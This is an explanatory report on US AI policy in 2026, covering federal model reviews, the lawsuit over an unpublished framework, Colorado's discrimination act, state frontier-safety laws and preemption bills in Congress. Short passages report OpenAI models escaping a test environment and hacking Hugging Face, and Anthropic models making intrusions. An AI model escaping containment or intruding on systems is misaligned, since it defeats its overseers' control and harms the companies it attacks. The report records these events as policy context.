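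Ten days later the administration used compulsion anyway, when the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), in a lawsuit discussed below, states that the government had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new models to customers the government had vetted. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them a cybersecurity model before releasing it later that month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls the month's events an "unprecedented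 expansion of federal oversight".

| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Send reports and test results | Offer models for up to 30 days of government access |
| Legal force | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with export controls in reserve |
| Models covered | Published threshold of computing power | Classified threshold of hacking ability |
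| Terms | Published | Unpublished |
| Releases stopped | None | Two models, for up to 18 days |

By this comparison, the government had more practical influence over AI developers in mid-2026 than under Biden, and less law behind it.

### The lawsuit over unpublished rules

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It briefed selected companies the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its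 AI framework* reports that the framework was expected to follow the evaluations already under way, and that companies left out of the briefing might struggle to decide whether to join. The White House had still not published the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September, alleging "a secret de facto regulatory regime". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) says that none of the agencies had produced any records in three weeks, and that one had said it would need more time because of "limited resources". The group also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software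 weaknesses that depends on legal protections for sharing information, which Congress has to keep renewing.

The group is suing for documents and has not asked the court to strike the framework down. The Center for Biological Diversity sought the same remedy over the unpublished lists of 2025. It is probably the only easy remedy, since a court can hardly review a rule it cannot see. The word "regime" is the plaintiff's, and the administration can reply that the order disclaims any licensing power. After the June directive, though, a developer had good reason to suspect that refusing could have consequences. Anthropic later told investors that it expected to remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny.

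### The Super Intelligence Force

Events in the summer made a purely hands-off policy harder to defend. In July OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then confirmed three intrusions by its own models. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", but on September 29 he signed an accord on frontier model safety with leading AI executives. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

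Early in October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The name is part of a wider campaign to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to obey an executive order requiring the change. In line with the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

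The centre kept working under its third name. On 16 October it joined two security agencies in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test AI agents, such as limiting the agents' network access and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In late November it asked for comments on a draft about evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

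Control of the centre, however, has been moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there, and that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run the centre about six months earlier. This may bring the testers closer to decisions, but it also ties them more closely to one president, because a new president normally replaces White House staff and has much less reason to replace the staff of a standards institute.

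*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the Force had given frontier developers until the 31st to hire external safety auditors. No federal statute requires such audits. But Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, does have legal powers as head of the Federal Trade Commission, which in October sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas about their security incidents and safeguards. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department has set up its own AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases and to act as its main link to Clayton's group.

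### Oversight without binding rules

Safety oversight had therefore returned by late 2026, in some ways stricter than before. A binding regulation would have taken much longer. Commerce took more than ten months to propose Biden's reporting rule and never finished it, while Trump's officials were reviewing new models within weeks of the June order. A voluntary, unpublished framework also probably needs no offsets under the ten-for-one budget.

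But the same features make the system easy to end. A future president could cancel Executive Order 14409 with a signature, and the current one could stop applying it without announcing it. Nobody could sue to keep it, since the order creates no enforceable rights. Earlier repeals often failed because an agency had skipped public comment or explained itself badly. The administration created this framework without public comment or a formal explanation, so it would need neither to drop it. Outsiders don't know the framework's terms, so they could not tell if officials had weakened them or properly measure how long the framework lasts.

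White House demand currently protects the system, but that demand changed direction twice in under two years. The export-control power is more durable because it comes from a statute, but officials can still choose whether to use it. Nothing in the record since January 2025 suggests that federal officials feel a similar demand for rules on discrimination by AI.

Congress could make safety oversight more durable by writing it into law. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which in their view formalises what the administration already does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and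 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

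## Which state AI laws has the executive tried to list, and what happened to Colorado's?

By 2026 most of the binding American rules written specifically for AI were state laws, which no president can repeal. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department does not seem to have published it by early December. Colorado's legislature replaced the one state law that Trump himself had singled out, an act against algorithmic discrimination, anyway. It did so in May 2026, about seven weeks before the act would have taken effect. Federal lawyers had joined a lawsuit against the act less than three weeks before it was replaced, but the state's governor had wanted changes since the day he signed it.

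### What Trump ordered in December 2025

In Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, Trump complained that fifty sets of state AI rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups. He also said that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models and that some regulate business beyond their borders. His only example in the text the White House issued was Colorado's act, which he thought might push models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

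The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish an evaluation naming the onerous laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national framework, along with any that the Justice Department should challenge. Almost any duty could fail that test. The order also sets a minimum, under which the list must include

- laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs"
- laws that may compel developers or deployers (the businesses that use AI systems) to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

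The truthful-outputs test is aimed at discrimination rules, but Trump did not define a truthful output. Suppose a hiring model scores applicants by how closely they resemble people the company has promoted. If managers overlooked good women in the past, the scores understate women's ability, and correcting them makes the model more accurate. If the scores predict performance equally well for both sexes, changing them just to even out hiring rates makes the model less accurate. A law against unequal effects could lead a company to make either change, although an employer could usually defend accurate scores as job-related.

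The disclosure test applies more to safety laws, which mostly require developers to disclose information. But to apply it, Commerce would have to conclude that the required disclosure is unconstitutional, which is much harder to defend than a claim that the paperwork is burdensome.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI only limit what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, wrongly describes child safety as exempt from the federal preemption efforts in general. The exemptions do not stop Commerce from listing a child-safety law, or the Justice Department from attacking one in court. In August 2026 the department filed a statement supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools,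 according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

| Step in the order | Responsible | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | Justice | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January, since merged into a larger group |
| List of onerous state laws | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Notice tying broadband money to the list | Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
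| Statement on deception and state laws | Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| Proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI | Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the list | Deadline not yet running |
| Proposal to Congress | White House advisers | No date | Published in March 2026 |

A federal disclosure standard that displaced conflicting state laws would be the most direct threat to state AI safety laws, but its deadline depends on a list that has not come out. The lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's statement, which the administration has used mainly against discrimination rules, did not have to wait for the list.

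### What officials can do about a law they cannot repeal

To remove a state AI law, the administration needs a court, Congress or the state itself to act.

The order's main route to the courts is the AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. According to the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general chaired it or named a substitute, and its members came from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division. Trump suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, and he allowed any other ground the attorney general thought sound. The preemption argument is weak because the federal government has kept so few AI regulations. Biden's proposed reporting rule for AI developers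 might have supported it, but the rule was never finalized.

Lawsuits are also slow. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, points out in a June 2026 note for the Washington Legal Foundation that each suit can challenge only one law and that the challenger must prove it invalid. He adds that the department relied on a private company to start the Colorado case and would find it harder to bring cases alone.

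Funding restrictions could work faster. The order told Commerce to deny states with listed laws any remaining funds under a federal broadband programme that are not for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider requiring states that receive their discretionary grants either to have no AI law that conflicts with the order's policy or to sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law while they receive the money. An agreement like this would move a law into the "unenforced" condition without changing its text. The grant requirements could also affect laws that Commerce never listed.

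The White House has also tried informal pressure. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* describes it calling legislators in Republican-led states to seek changes to bills it disliked, and the article compares the effort to whack-a-mole.

Congress could settle the matter with a preemption statute, but it has refused so far. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump's advisers sent Congress a four-page framework in March 2026, and in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. As Jung describes it, the draft would displace state rules aimed at the development of AI models for three years but leave in place general laws and rules on how people use AI. That would reverse the emphasis of Trump's order, since a state law on developers' safety plans could be displaced while a law on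 biased hiring software remained in force. The House Democrats' commission on AI was among the draft's early opponents.

### The list that has not appeared

Axios reported on 24 April 2026 that the Commerce list, the broadband notice and the trade commission's statement had all missed the March deadline. The commission replied that its statement would come out "very soon", and Commerce did not respond.

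In his note of 22 June, Jung reports that Commerce had still not published the list. Parts of the note may already have been out of date, because he wrote that Colorado's governor was expected to sign a replacement for the state's AI act, and the governor had signed it five weeks earlier. But no credible source since then suggests that the list came out later in the year.

Some websites have reported that the Commerce Department published its list. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives 11 March as the publication date and says the list includes Colorado's act and California's law on frontier AI. But six weeks after that date, Axios found that the list had not been published. The wiki's date is the deadline in the order, so somebody may have reported a planned publication as one that had happened. Law firms had also already published guesses about the contents.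 ZwillGen, for example, expected the list to cover bias testing, impact assessments and transparency duties. Anyone who relied on the wiki would wrongly count California's safety law as a listed rule. Colorado's act, which Trump named in the order itself, appears to be the only state AI law listed.

The department has not explained the delay. It may have found the legal judgements difficult, and Jung thinks the administration had turned its attention to Congress. The politics had also changed. By October, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), Commerce was managing the voluntary reviews of new models, so it would look inconsistent if it condemned states for asking developers to report on theirs. Curi describes an administration split between officials who want some oversight, such as the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and others who are wary of it, such as David Sacks.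 Sacks was the AI adviser whom Commerce had to consult about the list, and he had left that post by late May.

The Justice Department has also widened its work on AI. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the news site Nextgov, reports that an internal memo of 13 October put the AI Litigation Task Force under a wider AI task force, which is to pursue foreign states, criminal gangs and fraudsters who use AI. In the wider group's latest work, announced in December, the department explained how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at firms that develop or use AI (Justice Department, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*, 2026). The lawyers who sue states are now in the same group as prosecutors who want companies to keep tight controls on their AI, though the department has not given up the lawsuits.

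### The nominations from two members of Congress

On 19 February 2026 two Republican members of the House, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Lutnick to propose laws from their own states for the list. They named two discrimination rules, Colorado's act and New York City's law on hiring tools, and one safety law, New York State's RAISE Act, which puts duties on developers of advanced models.

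The objections differed from law to law. Evans (2026) calls Colorado's requirements vague, duplicative and technically infeasible, and cites a forecast from the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that they could leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and reduce its GDP by more than $4 billion by 2030. The letter contains no other cost estimate and no estimate of any law's benefits. In 1981, by contrast, Bush asked the people nominating rules to estimate both costs and benefits.

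The case against New York City's law is about disparate impact. Employers who use AI to hire must test for it "along intersectional lines", meaning for combinations such as race and sex together. Evans and Langworthy thought this departed from long-standing discrimination law. The intersectional part is unusual, but testing for unequal effects has been part of federal employment law since *Griggs* in 1971, and the calculation the city requires is much like the one in the four-fifths rule. It is also unclear whether Commerce could list the law, because the order covers state laws and this is a city ordinance, as they concede in their letter.

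The two members mainly argued that the RAISE Act made New York a national regulator of AI development, which could breach the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce. They also objected to audits, incident reports and liability. Some of their argument was already out of date, because it drew on criticism from May 2025 and on a version of the bill from before the governor signed it in December 2025.

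Someone who objects only to a state's jurisdiction could accept the same duty in federal law, but someone who objects to disparate impact would oppose it there too. By February 2026 the administration was also removing disparate impact from federal rules. In this small sample, critics of the safety law wanted a different regulator, while critics of the city's hiring law wanted no such rule anywhere. It is not known whether Commerce used the letter. The two members counted 145 AI-related state laws in 2025 alone, so a complete evaluation would have had many more laws to consider.

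### Colorado's act in court

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed Colorado's act in May 2024. It was the broadest state law on how businesses use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. The act required developers and deployers to take steps to prevent discrimination, including unintended discrimination, and to disclose certain information. It also let them use tools designed to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

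xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its argument, as Squire Patton Boggs (2026), a law firm, summarises it, was that the act would force developers to rebuild their models to express views that the state preferred, in breach of the First Amendment. The company also claimed that the act burdened interstate commerce and violated due process and equal protection.

The federal government asked to join the case on 24 April, its first move in court against a state AI law. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment by making companies prevent unintentional unequal effects by race and sex, while excusing discrimination meant to promote diversity. The first objection could apply to most disparate-impact laws, including those unrelated to AI. It would be of little use against a law on catastrophic risk, which does not mention protected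 groups.

No court has ruled on any of this. On the day the department stepped in, xAI and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a revised version of their request three days later. In *Minute Order*, Chung (2026) found that a pause would save the parties money, would not harm xAI, which did not oppose it, and was in the public interest. He did not consider whether the act was constitutional. Jung's description of the order as a victory in which the court "fully blocked enforcement" therefore overstates it.

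Weiser gave up little by agreeing. According to the joint motion, quoted in Law and the Workplace (2026), he did not plan to write rules under the act until the legislative session ended, or to enforce it until the rules were finished. The law firm Jenner & Block describes him as already sceptical of the act.

The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. Weiser may not pursue violations that happen up to 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking a law while a case continues. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its rules to make that request. If Colorado adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January, and the court will rule after that.

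### The replacement

Colorado's legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take steps | No separate duty; existing civil rights law applies |
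| Bias audits | Required | Dropped |
| Exception for promoting diversity | Yes | Dropped |
| Information for people affected | Some disclosure | Notice that a tool is in use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Human review of an adverse decision | | On request |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, later 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the overhaul removed the audits and the diversity provision. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking the company to court.

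The new law still addresses discrimination. It divides the blame between developer and deployer in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of these tools, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But companies no longer have to look for discrimination before someone complains. A rejected applicant will be able to learn what part the software played in her own case and ask a person to review the decision, but she won't learn how the software treated everyone else, which is the evidence she would need to show unequal effects.

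Colorado repealed its 2024 discrimination act and replaced it with a transparency law before the act's duties applied to any company. A study that followed only laws in force would miss the act, while one that started from enactment would record that it lasted two years and was never enforced.

### How much did federal pressure matter?

The timing suggests, but does not establish, that federal pressure led Colorado to revise its law. The state's legislators failed to agree on a revision in 2025, even in a special session that August, and only postponed the start date by five months. In 2026, just after the Justice Department joined the case, they passed a revision within two weeks of introducing it. The revision removed the diversity exception that the department had challenged.

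Colorado's own doubts about its act came earlier and explain more of what happened to it. Polis warned when he signed the act that it created a complex regulatory regime, and he later supported a federal law to override state AI rules, including Colorado's. In March 2026, before anybody sued, he published a plan to remove the bias audits and mitigation plans and rely on transparency notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Law that leaving such a bill to the last days of a session was normal, and the 30 June start date also set a deadline. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement, said of the earlier law when Polis signed the new one, "It was pretty aggressive," according to CBS News (2026).

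The absence of the diversity exception is weak evidence either way. It was an exception to the duty to prevent discrimination, so legislators had no use for it once they dropped that duty.

Legislators in other states also retreated from broad laws on AI bias, without a federal lawsuit. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, a report for the Associated Press, Levy (2026) writes that they did so after governors vetoed or derailed such laws as too hard on the industry. They kept passing narrower laws and working on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

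Federal pressure probably made the legislators hurry and may have strengthened the side that wanted a thorough rewrite, but it is unlikely to have decided the direction of the changes. The influence may partly have run the other way, since the governor's dislike of the law made it an obvious target. Evans and Langworthy quoted Polis's doubts as a reason for listing the act. Similarly, OIRA's 2001 list included five rules from late in the Clinton administration that the new administration was already delaying. Rules already in trouble tend to end up on lists, which can make the lists look more influential than they are.

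### The trade commission's argument

On 1 July 2026, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, proposed the statement that Trump had wanted by March. Its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments. Their main example of a bad state law was Colorado's act, which the announcement, FTC (2026), says "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output. But the revision had already removed the duty that the commission objected to, as Sequeira (2026) also noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The commission knew about the change, because the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls the act "recently revised".

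The commission reasoned that people expect an AI system to aim for the most accurate answer it can give, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another aim may be deceiving them. Avoiding liability under a state law on unequal effects could be such an aim. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the commission would not accept compliance with the state law as a defence. Federal law would prevail where the two conflict.

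The claim that state and federal law conflict is the weak step in the argument. The commission accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about what its model aims to do. If so, a company could obey both governments by adjusting its hiring model to satisfy a state and telling its customers. Where Congress hasn't expressly overridden state law, federal law usually displaces it only if nobody can comply with both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. Colorado's replacement law requires more openness about these tools, which would make a conflict even harder to find.

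The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in a comment (EFF, 2026) that the commission has no power to preempt state AI laws that Congress has not preempted. It adds that a federal body would breach the First Amendment by deciding which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the vague wording would let officials pressure companies informally.

A policy statement would not bind a court, and since *Loper Bright* judges would not have to defer to the commission's reading of its statute. It could still influence companies. A lender in a state that kept its own disparate-impact law might hesitate to correct its software if doing so could bring a federal investigation. Colorado's act is gone, but the commission's theory would also apply to these other state laws.

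## How have state AI safety laws fared?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI, and all three remained law in early December 2026. Nobody seems to have challenged any of them in court. Colorado's act on AI discrimination has fared much worse, but the comparison is early because only California's safety law has taken effect so far. The most serious threat to the three laws is a bipartisan proposal in Congress to replace them with federal duties.

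### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the main threshold in Biden's reporting duty. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one, how they protect the model's weights and how they control their internal use of it. A catastrophe is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model.

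The terms below come mostly from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by a non-profit whose members include technology companies and academics.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
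| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Top penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the laws caps the risk a model may pose. A developer writes its own plan and breaks the law mainly by failing to publish the plan, follow it or report an incident, so a plan that tolerated a great deal of risk could comply. According to Levy, even the Illinois audits check only whether a company is following its own policies. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold.

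### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Legislators chose this design after a stricter bill failed. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. If a covered model caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million.

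Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which still selects models by the computing power used to train them and adds a test of company size. The new law did not answer his published objection, but it placed a lighter burden on developers. It has no ban on release and no shutdown requirement, and before the final vote legislators removed a requirement for outside audits.

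New York's bill changed in a similar way after it passed. The version legislators approved in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the text close to California's, dropped the ban on releasing such models, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

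Illinois then went slightly further than the other two states by restoring audits, which California had given up. Still, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state bills with foreign rules and companies' voluntary commitments, shows that in general the states' most ambitious bills failed, and the ones that became law were modest and close to what the industry already did.

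Of the four safety bills that reached a governor, one was vetoed and another survived only in a much weaker form. That is not an especially good record, but the cuts came before the laws took effect. By the time companies had to comply with SB 53, its sponsors had given up the parts that companies disliked most. Colorado's governor, by contrast, signed a discrimination act he disliked and spent the next two years trying to change it.

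### Why the three laws have lasted so far

Timing is probably an important explanation. California's law had been in force for eleven months by early December, and the other two had not yet taken effect.

The politics have also been easier. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support, six months after Trump had ordered his government to list and challenge onerous state AI laws. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told Levy, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." A later legislature of either party would find it awkward to attack a bill with that much support.

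Few companies bear the costs of complying with state AI safety laws. The laws impose no duties on an employer, bank or landlord that uses AI, whereas Colorado's act would have covered all three. Most of the developers that do have duties were already meeting some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for managing dangerous capabilities before California required one. California's law makes it harder for them to abandon those plans quietly. It also holds less careful competitors to a similar standard, which a company that already follows its plan might welcome.

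Industry groups complain more about having to follow several laws than about what the laws require. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, presents the trade association's case, warning that companies face different definitions, duties and enforcement standards in different states and asking for "a consistent national approach". A federal law with the same duties could satisfy a company with that complaint. Two members of Congress had likewise objected mostly to New York setting national policy when they nominated the RAISE Act for the Commerce Department's list.

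Public incidents probably did less to help these laws pass than the timing suggests. California and New York acted before the security incidents of 2026, and Illinois legislators voted before OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment that July. The incidents do make it harder to argue for removing the laws. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, cited the July escape the same week in support of a federal incident-reporting law, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

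### Why nobody has sued

In June 2026, Levy reported that the White House had given no sign of taking any state to court over its AI law. Levy overlooked the Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado case, but seems to have been right about the safety laws. No later suit against them, public or private, has come to light.

The legal arguments are weaker here than in Colorado, where the department could object to the act's treatment of race and sex. Preemption is also a weak argument as long as no federal rule governs what frontier developers must publish. The remaining arguments rest on interstate commerce and the First Amendment. A company could argue that requiring it to publish a safety plan is compelled speech, an objection that Trump's order invited Commerce to raise. But courts tend to accept rules that require a business to disclose facts about its product. The company would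 also have to explain to a judge, and to its customers, why it wanted to keep its safety plan private. Waiting for Congress therefore looks easier than suing.

### Preemption in Congress, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This would have covered both safety and discrimination rules, but not laws that made AI easier to use. Supporters cut the period to five years in search of a compromise, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

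The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because the compromise had collapsed by the time of the vote and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it. By November, Republicans were promoting new preemption language, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Trump signed his order on state laws three weeks later, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. According to Levy's summary, it asked Congress to override state AI laws that were out of step with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* notes that most of the hundreds of state AI laws put no duties on developers or users of AI, so the dispute is over a small number of them.

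The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, was narrower than the moratorium and offered something in return. Its three-year ban would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how models are used or laws that apply generally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil rights and workplace protections among the general laws.

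Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the three safety laws, and used "preempt" only for two other Californian laws, on training data summaries and watermarks. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill makes no such distinction, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the bill's language could displace all three safety laws.

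Most discrimination laws would have survived the draft, including New York City's requirement that employers audit their hiring tools. The outcome is less clear for laws that cover both the use and the development of AI. Suppose a state required employers to check a hiring tool for bias, and required the tool's developer to test its training data before selling the tool. The employer's duty would stand because it concerns use, but the developer's duty could fall. Colorado's 2024 act had put duties on both users and developers, and the draft might have preserved only the duties on users. The Future of Privacy Forum expected that courts and regulators would have to settle many such cases.

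### What Congress would give in exchange

The June draft included federal versions of most of the state duties and also required outside inspections. Within a year, and every six months after that, large developers would have had to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. This went further than Illinois's audits, which check whether a company is following its own plan. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, which had been receiving $15 million.

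Safety groups accepted much of the draft but objected to how far it would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call that the minimum now set by state laws would become a "federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

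The sponsors made changes in that direction. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the frontier-safety part of the draft.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Outside checks | Illinois only, on whether the company follows its plan | Licensed inspectors, every six months | Yearly audits for large developers, plus continuing inspection of the very largest |
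| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Top penalty | $1 million or $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day, more for defying an emergency order |
| State laws displaced | | Laws on developing models, for three years | Laws putting new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, with no end date |

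The 72-hour deadline comes from *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong that also supports a public register of frontier developers and their owners. The bill's middle tier, for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would cover companies that the state laws mostly miss. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on training would have to publish a framework and undergo audits under the bill, but would be too small for California's main duties. Conversely, a company with $600 million in revenue that had trained one frontier model for $300 million would need a framework under California law but would have much lighter federal duties.

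It is unclear whether the federal or state penalties are tougher. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft might be more lenient because it caps penalties at $1 million a day, while a state could perhaps punish several violations on one day. But if a company failed to publish its plan for 30 days, the federal penalty could reach $30 million, whereas a court might treat the failure as a single violation of SB 53, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

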